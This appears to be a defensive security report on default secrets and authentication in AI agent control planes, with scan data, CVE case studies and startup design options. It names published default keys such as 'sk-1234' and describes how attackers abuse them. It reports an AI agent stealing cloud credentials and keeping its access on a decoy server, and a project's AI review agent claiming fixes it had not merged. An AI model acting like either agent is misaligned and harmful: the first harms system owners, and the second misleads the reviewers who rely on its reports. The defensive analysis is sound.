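# Secure defaults for AI agent control planes that hold credentials for many tools

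## What is an agent control plane, and what does "secure by default" mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task and carries it out with tools such as a file store, a mailbox or a cloud account. An agent control plane is the administrative service behind such agents. It registers and configures them, issues and checks the tokens they use to identify themselves, and holds *tool credentials*, which are the keys and passwords that outside tools accept. Some control planes instead act as brokers, fetching or creating a tool credential when an agent needs one.

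The parts of a control plane vary by product. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a deployed system with an administrator console, a gateway in front of the management interface, an identity service that attests to each agent's identity, and a database for records. A separate key-management service holds the signing keys and never exports them. All model or tool requests pass through the *gateway*, which in small products may be nearly the whole control plane.

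This report uses three open-source systems as recurring examples. LiteLLM is a model gateway that forwards requests from applications to many different model providers. PraisonAI is a framework for building systems of cooperating agents, according to the *PraisonAI* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. OpenClaw is a self-hosted assistant that people reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. All its traffic runs through one gateway process, which the README on GitHub's *OpenClaw* page calls "just the control plane".

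### One request and the credentials behind it

*Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read the fourth-quarter financial documents and email a summary to a colleague. Suppose the agent reaches both the model and the tools through a control plane.

The user logs in, and the agent's application receives the instruction with proof of who sent it. To call the model, the agent sends the prompt to the gateway with its own token. In LiteLLM this token is a *virtual key*, which operators give to applications instead of the model provider's real key. LiteLLM's *Quickstart* explains that each virtual key can have its own budget, rate limits and list of permitted models. The gateway checks these, then forwards the prompt using the provider's key, which the agent never sees.

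The model responds with a request to read the files. The agent passes that call to the control plane, again with its token. The control plane checks that the token permits the call, attaches the document store's credential, and forwards the call. The model receives the documents' text, writes its summary, and requests the email tool. The control plane runs the same check and this time attaches the mail system's credential. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI applications to tools, and LiteLLM's virtual keys can list the permitted MCP tools as well as the permitted models.

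Two more secrets are never sent with the request, but the system's security depends on them. The *master key* gives full administrative rights over the gateway. In LiteLLM, it authorizes every management call and, by default, is also the dashboard password. The *signing key* is used by control planes that issue signed tokens to sign them.

| Credential | Who presents it | Who accepts it | What a thief could do with it |
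|---|---|---|---|
| User's login | The user | The agent's application | Give the agent orders as that user |
| Agent's token | The agent | The control plane | Use the models and tools that the token covers |
| Model provider's key | The gateway | The model provider | Run models at the owner's expense |
| Document store credential | The control plane | The document store | Read whatever that account can read |
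| Mail credential | The control plane | The mail system | Send mail from that account |
| Master key | An administrator | The gateway | Change any setting, create new keys, use everything behind the gateway |
| Signing key | Nobody; the control plane signs with it | No service | Make valid tokens in anyone's name |

### How a token earns trust

An agent's token is usually a *bearer token*, meaning that it works for anyone who holds it. This matters more for agents than for people. Agents' tokens typically last longer than human users' session tokens, according to *AI Identity* (2026), and are more likely to pass through untrusted intermediaries, such as tool servers and sub-agents, that could copy them. A stricter design also makes the holder prove its identity, so that a stolen token is not enough on its own. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed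 AI agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which the verifier sends the agent a random string, the agent signs it with a private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the agent's public key.

*Verifying* a token means checking that it is genuine. A control plane can do this by keeping a record of every token it has issued and looking up each token it receives. LiteLLM handles its virtual keys this way, which is why they need a database. The alternative is a signed token, usually a JWT (JSON Web Token). A JWT has a header that specifies the signing method, a set of claims, and a signature. The claims specify who the token represents, and usually also which service should accept it and when it expires.

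In the simplest version, the signature is a keyed checksum. The issuer computes *s* = HMAC(*K*, *m*), where *K* is the signing key and *m* is the header and claims together, and attaches *s* to the token. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly compute without *K*. The verifier, who also has *K*, repeats the computation. If the results match, someone with *K* made the token and nobody has altered it since. Changing even one letter of the user's name in *m* would require a different *s*. Verifying a token doesn't require a database lookup, so many services can check tokens on their own.

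To *mint* a credential is to create a new valid one. When services share the key *K*, any service that can verify a token can also mint one. Other signature methods avoid this by using a private key to sign tokens and a public key that can only verify them. With either method, a valid signature shows that someone holding the signing key made the token, but not whether they obtained the key legitimately.

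MITRE's *CVE-2026-47410* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, covers versions of PraisonAI Platform that used a fixed string from the public source code as the signing key if an installation had not set its own. Anyone who had read that code could create a token for any existing user, including workspace owners and administrators, and the token would pass verification because its signature was valid.

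### Many keys in one place

Suppose a company has 20 agents that each use the same 10 tools. Without a control plane, there may be 200 copies of tool credentials in configuration files and in the memory of running programs, and an intruder who takes over one agent gets ten of them. With a control plane, there are ten copies in one place, and the agents hold only tokens. An administrator can also cut off a misbehaving agent without changing the mail system's password. These benefits are much of the reason for having a control plane.

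An intruder who takes over the control plane can use every connected service on behalf of every agent. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* says that an AI gateway such as LiteLLM "holds the keys to everything behind it": the keys for each model provider, the database of users, and the administrator's login. The intruder doesn't need to copy the credentials, because the control plane attaches them to any request it accepts. Encrypting the stored credentials, as LiteLLM does with a separate *salt key*, helps if someone steals only the database, but it doesn't stop an intruder whose requests the running gateway accepts, because the gateway decrypts the credentials for those requests.

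Research designs depend just as heavily on the control plane. Rajagopalan and Rao prove strong properties for their system, including that combining policies can never grant an agent more than the separate policies would. They assume that the control plane services, which they list as the agent registry, the policy store, logging and routing, are trustworthy and that access controls protect their administration. This assumption is reasonable for a proof, but it is false in an installation where a stranger can log in as administrator, and the guarantees no longer hold there.

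### What "secure by default" means

The idea behind "secure by default" is older than the phrase. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is *fail-safe defaults*: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the system's rules define the conditions for granting it.

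Designers of large systems are certain to make mistakes, and Saltzer and Schroeder argue that these are easier to detect when the rules list who may enter, because a legitimate user who was left out is likely to complain. If the rules instead list who may not enter, an omission lets in someone who should have been kept out, and nobody notices in normal use. Another of the eight principles, *complete mediation*, requires a check on every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder explicitly extended it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. A control plane that checks every token in normal operation but lets anyone in during startup would violate this principle.

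For agents, the principle means they should *fail closed*, or refuse to proceed when a secret, a setting or a check is missing. To *fail open* is to carry on anyway. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies this rule to an agent's actions, each of which goes ahead only if every applicable layer of enforcement has positively done its part. If a layer doesn't respond, the action is refused.

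Refusing a request is not always safe. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that the usual reading of Saltzer and Schroeder may no longer be enough for connected cars and planes, where denying access can be dangerous. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* gives the helpful example of an emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave when they must. When a control plane's tools are mailboxes and document stores, a refusal normally wastes time and money. When they include physical machinery, designers need to think more about what stopping does.

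The modern phrase has a wider meaning. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which gives guidance to software makers. It defines secure-by-default products as "resilient against prevalent exploitation techniques out of the box without additional charge". Customers should not have to take extra steps for this protection, and the product should make them acutely aware of the added risk when they move away from the safe settings. The guidance recommends that products not ship with a password that all customers share, and that the administrator have to set a strong one during installation. It also recommends replacing the *hardening guide*, a list of things to do before the product is safe, with a *loosening guide*, which assumes the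 product is already safe and explains the risk of relaxing each setting. CISA's reasons are that many organizations never learn the hardening guide exists and that attackers can use it to find weak points.

That guidance covers software in general. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies added guidance on adopting agentic AI (CISA, 2026). According to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), it was the first guidance from the Five Eyes countries on that subject.

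Saltzer and Schroeder's principle applies to a single access decision, while CISA's definition applies to the product as delivered, so a system can satisfy one and fail the other. PraisonAI Platform rejected any token without a valid signature, which is a fail-safe default for an access rule. But an unconfigured installation used a publicly known signing key, so anyone who could reach it could sign a valid token. A useful test for a control plane is therefore to install it by the shortest documented route, change nothing, and check whether a stranger who can reach it gets access to anything.

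### Where defaults sit

Applying that test means looking in three places, and each calls for its own repair.

Some defaults are values in the program's code, such as PraisonAI's fallback signing key. The program had a safety check against using this key, but the check ran only if a second setting identified the installation as something other than a development environment. That setting defaulted to development, so the check did not run unless someone changed the setting. A reviewer can find values like these by reading the source, and the repair is to delete them.

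Other defaults are set in examples and deployment files, which people copy. A sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features* sets the master key to "sk-1234". A review of the code would miss this value because the program does not supply it, but Zenity Labs reports that many operators leave the documentation's example key in place. LiteLLM's Quickstart now has the user run a command that generates a random master key and salt key, and the current example in LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* reads the master key from the environment instead of printing one. These changes protect people who copy the new examples, but they don't change configuration files copied from the old ones.

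The remaining kind of default is what the program does when a setting is absent and nothing fills the gap. An older version of LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* page marked the master key as optional and noted that calls would require a key if the operator had set one. This implied that calls required no key otherwise, and Zenity Labs' 2026 research describes a LiteLLM gateway with no master key as accepting any request. The Quickstart, by contrast, describes a gateway that refuses to start without a master key, and a deployment file that does the same. It matters whether the check is in the gateway or the deployment file, because a check in the deployment file protects only the people who use that file.

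A missing setting can also have different effects in different environments. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration* page, if no network address is set on an ordinary computer, the gateway listens only on *loopback*, the address that only programs on the same machine can reach. In a container, a packaged environment for running software, a gateway without that setting listens on all network interfaces. OpenClaw also requires authentication to be configured before the gateway will start on anything wider than loopback. The setup wizard generates a token by default, and users must deliberately choose to run without authentication, an option the wizard does not offer.

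### An unsafe default is not an ordinary bug

MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has a separate entry for insecure defaults. The entry, *Initialization of a Resource with an Insecure Default*, describes a product that sets a default "intended to be changed by the administrator, but the default is not secure". According to the longer description, reproduced in CVEFeed's *CWE-1188* (2019), developers usually do this to make the product as open and easy to use as possible, assuming that the administrator can or should change the default later.

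An unsafe default works as the program's developers intended, but it exposes only the installations that keep it. Upgrading may leave them exposed, because the operator's own files now contain the unsafe value. An ordinary bug makes the program do something its developers never meant. In 2026, for example, LiteLLM's route for changing the gateway's configuration did not check that the caller was an administrator, so a read-only account could rewrite settings and then gain full control. The bug affected careful and careless operators alike, and upgrading fixed it.

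The official labels do not exactly match this distinction. The record for PraisonAI's signing key lists it under hard-coded keys and hard-coded credentials rather than insecure defaults, so counting only the entries labeled as insecure defaults will miss some unsafe defaults.

The two kinds of flaw also make each other worse. In principle, LiteLLM's bug required the attacker to have at least a read-only account. Zenity Labs ran decoy servers to watch the attacks and saw no such accounts in use. The vast majority of requests carried either no credential or a well-known default master key. On a gateway that accepts either, the sender is already an administrator and does not need the bug.

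## How often are control planes left open, and how quickly are they attacked?

Zenity Labs' decoys recorded strangers trying default keys, but decoys can't be used to measure how many real gateways accept those keys. Researchers estimate that number by scanning the internet. They first look for signs of a particular product using a search engine such as Shodan or FOFA, which constantly connects to public addresses and indexes whatever responds. Then they contact each candidate to confirm what it is and check whether it lets them in without a credential.

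These scans miss control planes on private networks and behind firewalls, so they measure the share left open only among installations that strangers can reach. Nobody knows the share among private installations. It could be higher, because operators who trust their own network have less reason to set a key. An outsider would still have to get into that network first.

### LiteLLM gateways

The most direct figure comes from the cloud security company Wiz. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that 9.6% of 3,074 public LiteLLM gateways either accepted the documentation's example master key, "sk-1234", or required no authentication. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that Wiz found the gateways through Shodan in February 2026 and that 294 of them accepted the example key. Of these, 191 had no master key and would have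 accepted anything, and the other 103 still had the example value.

About 6% of the gateways were open because nobody had set a key and the program ran without one. About 3% were open because someone had kept the example key from the documentation. A better example would mainly help this smaller group.

The scan does not show how many of these 294 gateways held provider keys worth stealing, and some may not have been real gateways. When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 instances, about 28 times as many as in its earlier scan. Most of them appeared to be test systems or *honeypots*, decoy servers that researchers run to record attacks. The Hacker News concludes that the two counts cannot be compared and that no current figure exists.

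Honeypots may also have affected the February scan, though to a smaller degree. Zenity Labs was already running LiteLLM honeypots that month, and people who run honeypots have good reason to make them accept the example key. If, for example, 50 of the 294 open gateways were honeypots, the share of real gateways that were open would be about 8% instead of 9.6%.

### MCP servers

An MCP server, the program that offers tools through MCP, is usually much smaller than a control plane, but a remote one often holds the credential for the service behind it. Microsoft found servers that carried out each request with their own permissions instead of the caller's. If such a server had no authentication, anyone who connected to it could use internal systems such as HR software and private code repositories.

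The largest count, from May 2026, is in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They found 28,715 candidate addresses through FOFA and Shodan and sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. They kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found only one that was not an MCP server.

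Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let callers use their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or key. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, a standard in which an application receives a token after a user logs in and approves access.

Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. But one was a customer database meant for internal use, and any caller could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The paper does not give the size of the sample, so the rate of harmful exposure can't be calculated, but it is presumably much lower than 40.55%.

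The same team tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. This result may not hold for all of the 2,428, because the 119 were far from a random sample. The researchers started with the 1,118 servers that advertised *dynamic client registration*, which lets an application sign itself up with the login service without anyone's approval. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls.

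The most common flaw by far, found on 114 of the 119 servers, was that the same registration feature let an anonymous applicant register any return address. An attacker could therefore have the result of a victim's login sent to the attacker's own server. The sample included only servers with this feature and left out many of the better protected ones. Many of the flaws also work only if a victim follows a link and approves a request. The study is strong evidence that servers with open registration often implement OAuth badly, but it does not show that a stranger could gain access to all 119.

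### "No OAuth" is not "no authentication"

A second study of MCP servers, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), has a much more alarming headline number. Of the 414 servers whose behavior it tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Those 414 were among 640 servers the study confirmed after combining eleven sources, including certificate logs and public directories of MCP servers, in four runs between July 15 and July 24, 2026.

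In the discussion, Padilla calls this a "rate of unauthenticated servers", which is a mistake because a server without OAuth can still require a fixed token or a key. Only the July 21 run included a count of servers whose tools needed no credential of any kind, which was 106 out of 464, or 23%. That is probably too high an estimate for public MCP servers in general, because Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed the opening exchange, which excluded servers that responded with an authentication error.

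Zhou and colleagues' figures can be compared with both of Padilla's. In their data, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth, counting both the open servers and those with a fixed token or key. The share without OAuth was therefore 70% in May and 92% in July, while the share without any authentication was 41% in May and 23% in July. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so I wouldn't conclude from the first comparison that security had collapsed, or from the second that it had improved a lot.

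The set of exposed servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared. Padilla suspects that critical servers more often support working systems, though 41 is a small sample.

Microsoft reported a lower figure in May 2026, saying that 15% of remote MCP servers were "severely insecure", meaning that they gave unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and operations. The figure comes from Microsoft's cloud security product, Defender for Cloud, rather than an internet scan, and Microsoft doesn't give the number of servers or the period covered. Microsoft's definition is also narrower, so its 15% and the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues could both be right. A demonstration server with no authentication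 and nothing to protect counts as open only under Zhou and colleagues' definition.

### Other self-hosted AI services

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a survey by the security company Intruder that covered a wider range of software. Intruder searched the public logs of website certificates for host names that suggest AI, such as ones starting with "ai" or "llm", and found about a million exposed services. The page is undated but cites a September 2025 finding as earlier work.

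The results varied widely by product. Of more than 5,200 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware, 1,652 responded to a prompt without requiring a credential. The figure was 92 of more than 2,650 for Flowise, a tool for building agents; 25 of more than 300 for Langflow, a similar tool; and 24 of more than 12,000 for Open WebUI, a chat interface.

Intruder used the same method to find all four products, so the gap between 0.2% for Open WebUI and about 31% for Ollama is more informative than a gap between two separate studies. We would expect such a gap if the products' defaults matter a lot, but it doesn't prove that they do, because people who install a chat interface for their colleagues may also be more careful than people who try out a model at home.

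Flowise is the closest of the four to a control plane. On one open Flowise server, Intruder could see a list of stored credentials but not their values. An attacker might still have been able to use the credentials through the agent's tools.

### Why the percentages don't combine

| Study | Date | Source of the servers | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shriki | February 2026 | Shodan | LiteLLM gateways that accept the example key | 294 of 3,074 (9.6%) |
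| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | FOFA and Shodan | MCP servers with no authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources | MCP servers with no OAuth | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Padilla | July 21, 2026 | Eleven sources | MCP servers whose tools need no credential | 106 of 464 (23%) |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Defender for Cloud | MCP servers that expose sensitive access | 15%, total not given |
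| Marr | Undated | Host names in certificate logs | Ollama servers that respond to anyone | 1,652 of over 5,200 (about 31%) |

Averaging these results would not give the chance that a given control plane is open. Of the two largest studies with a clear count of open servers, Wiz's and Zhou and colleagues', one counted LiteLLM gateways and the other counted MCP servers. The plain average of their percentages is 25%, but pooling their servers gives 32%, because Zhou and colleagues found more than twice as many servers.

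Marr makes the corresponding mistake about change over time, comparing Intruder's 31% for Ollama with the 18% that Cisco reported in September 2025 and concluding that the problem is "trending upwards". It may be, but showing this would require repeating the same search with the same test and checking that the share of decoys had not changed. Wiz repeated its scan, but decoys made the second count useless for measuring a trend.

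The scans found hundreds of open LiteLLM installations and thousands of open MCP servers. These counts matter more than the percentages to an attacker who can easily try every public address.

### What attackers try

Zenity Labs' decoy gateways received about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions between February and June 2026, or roughly 26 a day across all the decoys. Zenity Labs does not say how many decoys it ran, so the rate for a single gateway is unknown. The requests came from 73 internet addresses. The senders guessed "sk-1234" and other placeholder keys, such as "sk-admin". Some tried to create new administrator accounts, and others tried to delete models.

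A second investigation, Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel*, examines attempts to make a gateway send one of its stored keys to an outside address. Zenity replayed the captured request against a real gateway. The request worked when the gateway had no master key, and also with the example key if the operator hadn't changed it. The attackers apparently designed the attack for unconfigured installations.

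Other decoys show what some attackers do after getting in. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sessions in which attackers used LiteLLM's default key and asked the model to name itself. According to Wiz, knowing the provider helps an attacker decide whether to steal the key, run models at the owner's expense, or move on. Sekoia, another security company, ran a decoy Flowise server, where one attacker stole the credentials and tried to misuse the agent.

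Some attackers now use AI agents to search exposed AI applications for API keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes one such campaign, which Amazon detected with its decoy network, MadPot. The attackers used an open-source AI tool called ARTEX. According to Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, attempts against AI systems recorded by MadPot rose by about 800% in six months. The number recorded depends partly on how many decoys pose as AI software, so the rise is weak evidence about the risk to any one installation.

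Decoys record attempted attacks but have no real victims, while Microsoft's report gives some evidence from real systems. The default installation of Mage AI, a platform for building data and AI pipelines, used to expose an interface to the internet that required no authentication and could run system commands. Microsoft saw attackers exploiting installations with this default. Mage AI has since turned authentication on by default.

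### From disclosure to attack

The best-documented case of a fast response to an advisory involves an older PraisonAI server component that shipped with authentication turned off, which is a separate flaw from the fallback signing key. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) gives the timeline from decoys run by the security company Sysdig. GitHub published the advisory on May 11, 2026, at 13:56:16 UTC. At 17:32:50, a scanner made a general sweep for exposed files and login pages. Eight minutes later, the same address sent about 70 requests aimed at AI agent software. At 17:40:55, 3 hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds after publication, it sent one that matched the advisory exactly.

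That request only listed the configured agents, which was enough to confirm the flaw. The scanner never triggered the agents' workflow. Clark interprets this as a validation step, in which the scanner identifies exploitable machines and leaves the attack to other tools. However, this was one scanner at one address, and its owner's intentions are unknown. The measured time is also specific to the first matching probe that reached Sysdig's decoys. Someone may have probed other machines sooner, and a typical PraisonAI installation may have gone untouched for much longer.

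Attacks on LiteLLM's missing administrator check followed a similar pattern, but more slowly. MITRE's catalogue listed the flaw on April 6, 2026, and Zenity Labs saw the first requests probing the affected function the next day. Requests that used the flaw to read secret files did not arrive until May 5. Counting from the listing date can also miss earlier attacks. Wiz warns that attackers often begin when a fix appears in a project's public code, before the flaw is listed.

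An unsafe default may have no starting point from which to measure the time to attack. LiteLLM's public documentation included an example key, so attackers could try it on a new gateway as soon as it went online.

Attackers can use a stolen credential almost immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) planted fake Amazon cloud credentials, which raised an alert when used, on a set of decoys. Over six days, one operator working from six machines stole 53 of the credentials and tried to run a model with each one within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator's script also looked for the configuration files of AI coding tools, where people often leave keys.

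An AI agent was just as fast in an incident that Amazon published on December 3, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that the agent connected to a decoy MCP server and requested its list of tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it picked out the tool that returned cloud credentials, and it had tested the credentials within ten seconds. It went on to take 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including setting up scheduled jobs to preserve its access. An administrator alerted at the moment of the theft would have had almost no time to revoke the credentials before the agent first used them.

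## What should a service do at startup when a secret is missing?

If attackers can use a stolen credential within ten seconds, an operator has no time to notice and correct a mistake, so the installation has to be safe from the moment it opens a network port. A control plane that signs tokens needs a signing key by then, but often nobody has set one on a new installation.

A service that is missing a secret can refuse to start, generate a random key, or use a hardcoded value. PraisonAI Platform used a hardcoded value, and the project needed two attempts to fix the problem.

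### PraisonAI's published signing key

PraisonAI Platform read its signing key from the environment variable `PLATFORM_JWT_SECRET`, which defaulted to the published string "dev-secret-change-me". The startup guard against this fallback key was off by default, because `PLATFORM_ENV`, the variable that described the kind of installation, defaulted to "dev".

| Signing key | Environment unset | Environment "dev" | Environment "prod" |
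|---|---|---|---|
| Unset | Starts with the published key | Starts with the published key | Refuses to start |
| Set, but blank | Starts with an empty key | Starts with an empty key | Starts with an empty key |
| Set to a private random value | Starts safely | Starts safely | Starts safely |

An operator who installs the package and runs it without setting anything gets the result in the top left cell. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3524* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that a guard that relies on operators to declare "production" can't protect the ones who forgot to declare anything. Those operators were the ones who needed the guard, since someone who knew to set `PLATFORM_ENV` had probably read about the signing key too.

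The variables were also easy to forget, because the documented start command set neither, and according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3525* (2026), neither did any deployment file in the project's repository. PraisonAI's *Platform Authentication Configuration* states that an unset `PLATFORM_ENV` means production, but the code quoted on the same page treats it as "dev". Another page of PraisonAI's documentation lists the default correctly. An operator who read only the first page and forgot to set the key would expect an error but get a working server with a publicly known signing key.

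In the flaw's catalogue entry, GitHub rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. To impersonate a particular workspace owner, an attacker must first learn that owner's user ID, which is a long random value, but any other member of the workspace could look it up.

### Why version 0.1.4 did not fix it

The first advisory came out on May 29, 2026, and GitLab's advisory database lists version 0.1.4 as the fix. The advisory's text, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-479*, described the right repair, which was to refuse to start whenever the key is the published default, regardless of any environment variable. Version 0.1.4 instead copied the existing guard, with the same condition, into the function that issues a token when a user logs in.

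The copy of the guard in the login function could hardly ever do anything. When `PLATFORM_ENV` was unset, the condition was false for both guards, so neither acted. When it was set to "prod", the original guard stopped the program at startup, before anyone could reach the login function. The copy was also in the wrong place, because an attacker who knows the signing key can forge a token without logging in. The server has to reject the forged token when it arrives, which it can't do if it uses the published key itself.

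On May 30, a day after the advisory, a researcher installed 0.1.4 with both variables unset and found that it still accepted a token signed with the published string. Kai Aizen, a security researcher, separately reported the same result. GitLab's *GHSA-f38v-77qj-h4jq* (2026) dates the advisory about the incomplete fix to June 18. The flaw then received a second catalogue number, and Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-57148* lists 0.1.6 as the fixed version.

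The original catalogue entry, last updated on July 22, still lists 0.1.4 as the patched version. An operator who relied on that entry alone would upgrade to a vulnerable release and believe the vulnerability was fixed.

### What the second fix does

An outside contributor, ulsreall (2026), wrote the change behind version 0.1.6 in *fix*, a pull request that the project merged on June 2. If the signing key and `PLATFORM_ENV` are both unset, the program now generates a random key, keeps it only in memory, and prints a warning. The published string is still available, but only if `PLATFORM_ENV` is explicitly set to "dev".

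It is less clear what happens in the other cases. The contributor wrote that the service would refuse to start when the environment is "prod" and the key is missing, but a reviewer noticed that the submitted code generated a temporary key in that case too. Another reviewer noticed that a blank key still passed every check. The project's AI review agent reported fixing both problems. However, the merged change contains only one commit, and in a later comment the agent listed the blank key among the things still to fix.

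Both possible behaviors for "prod" prevent forgery with the published string. But if 0.1.6 accepts a blank key, that would be dangerous, since an empty string is even easier to guess than a published one. Operators can avoid the uncertainty by setting a long random key.

### LiteLLM's master key is also a switch

PraisonAI Platform always checked tokens, but the published key made the check useless. LiteLLM's master key was the administrator's credential, and setting it also turned authentication on, so LiteLLM skipped the check if the key was missing. The Hacker News reports that before version 1.82.0-stable, a gateway that started without a master key gave every incoming request full administrative rights. About two-thirds of the open gateways in Wiz's February scan had no key.

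Under this design, a gateway can lose its protection without anyone noticing. Suppose an operator sets a master key, and a colleague later misspells the variable's name in a new deployment file. The gateway restarts with authentication off. Applications that use it keep working without errors because it now accepts every request. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of unnoticed failure in systems that allow access unless a rule forbids it.

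LiteLLM 1.82.0-stable stopped granting administrative rights automatically. The Quickstart now describes a gateway that refuses to start without a master key, though it isn't clear whether every way of starting the program enforces this.

Refusing to start without a key also doesn't stop a service from running with an example key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that, according to Wiz, LiteLLM still ships with "sk-1234" as its master key in Docker Compose and pip installations. A gateway with that value has a master key, so it starts normally.

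A safer design keeps the credential separate from the setting that turns authentication on or off. Authentication is on unless the operator explicitly turns it off, and a missing credential is an error. OpenClaw works this way. Its *Network exposure* describes the authentication mode as a separate setting, and a gateway with no valid way to authenticate callers refuses their connections.

### Warning or refusing: the Superset precedent

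Developers often prefer that a service log a warning about a missing secret rather than refuse to start, because a program that won't start makes a bad first impression. Apache Superset, a web application for exploring and charting data, has used both approaches, and scans of public servers give a rough measure of how well each worked.

Superset holds the passwords of the databases it connects to. Like PraisonAI Platform, it shipped with a published signing key (CVE-2023-27524). Anyone who knew the key could forge an administrator's session cookie. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai described the flaw in *CVE-2023-27524* (2023) and reported a later scan in *Apache Superset Part II* (2023).

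| Scan | What Superset did with a default key | Public servers using a default key |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Started normally | 918 of 1,288 (71%) |
| February 2023 | Since January 2022, started and logged a warning | 2,124 of 3,176 (67%) |
| September 2023 | Since April 2023, refused to start | 2,076 of 3,842 (54%) |

The warning seems to have had very little effect. Between the first two scans, the number of public servers grew by 1,888 and the number using a default key grew by 1,206, almost two-thirds as much. Between the last two scans, the total grew by 666 while the number using a default key fell by 48.

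We would expect this if refusing to start protected nearly all new installations and few old ones, since an old server is affected only when its operator upgrades. But the scans didn't follow individual servers, and the press covered the flaw widely in the month the new version came out, so some of the improvement may have come from publicity.

Superset's startup check didn't recognize a different published key in its Docker Compose file, so people who used that file could still run a server with a key that anyone could look up.

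### Four designs and their costs

*Refusing to start* is the simplest design and the easiest to verify. It adds a few minutes of work for the operator during installation, and it can cause an outage later if the service restarts while the system that supplies its secrets is down.

The error message should name the missing setting and include a command that generates a good value, without mentioning a way around the check. PraisonAI's message included an instruction to set a strong random value, but also a note that setting `PLATFORM_ENV` to "dev" would suppress the check. Someone trying to restart a crashed service at night may well choose the second option.

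*Generating a secret once and storing it* removes the work for the operator. The service creates a random key on its first start, saves it, and reads it back on every later start. The difficulty is that large installations run several *replicas*, identical copies of the service that share the traffic, and all of them need the same key. If two replicas start together on an empty database, each may generate its own. The usual solution is an operation that writes a value only if none exists yet:

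```
candidate = 32 random bytes
store.write_if_absent("signing_key", candidate)
signing_key = store.read("signing_key")
```

Both replicas run all three lines. Only one write succeeds, and both then read the same key. If the store is unreachable, the service should refuse to start, since a replica that generated its own key would reject tokens issued by the others.

The stored key needs protection too. If it sits in the same database as the user accounts, someone who steals a copy of the database can mint tokens. The storage also has to outlast the program. If a container saves the key on its own temporary disk, each replacement container will generate a new one.

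*Using a temporary secret* means generating a random key at startup and never saving it. Outsiders can't know the key, so they can't use it to forge tokens, but every restart invalidates all existing tokens. PraisonAI's tokens last 30 days by default, so people would have to log in again long before they expected to. An unattended agent might stop working because nobody is there to log it in.

With several replicas, a temporary key breaks the service even without a restart. Apache Airflow's *JWT Token Authentication* describes this problem in Airflow, a program that schedules data-processing jobs. When the operator has configured no secret, each Airflow process generates its own random key at startup, and authentication fails in installations with several components. If a load balancer distributes requests evenly among *n* replicas with different keys, a token works on about 1/*n* of requests,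 so with three replicas about two out of three requests fail. The failures look random, and an operator could spend hours looking for the cause in the wrong place.

Google's automated reviewer raised this objection to PraisonAI's second fix and recommended refusing to start instead. The project's own review agent argued that a plain refusal would make development harder. An explicit development mode addresses both concerns. The advisories on version 0.1.4 suggested two versions of it. One generates a random key for each run, but only if the operator asks for development mode. The other uses a flag such as `PLATFORM_ALLOW_DEV_SECRET=true` to permit the published string. A security team can search its deployment files for the flag, but the random key is safer because a development server accidentally exposed to the internet still has a key that nobody else knows.

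*Requiring a setup step* suits credentials that a person will use, such as a master key or an administrator's password. OpenClaw's setup wizard creates a token even for a gateway that listens only on loopback. LiteLLM has moved partway toward this design. Its *Security Best Practices* advises operators to use the dashboard login that accepts the master key only to get started, then create a named account for each administrator and disable the shared login.

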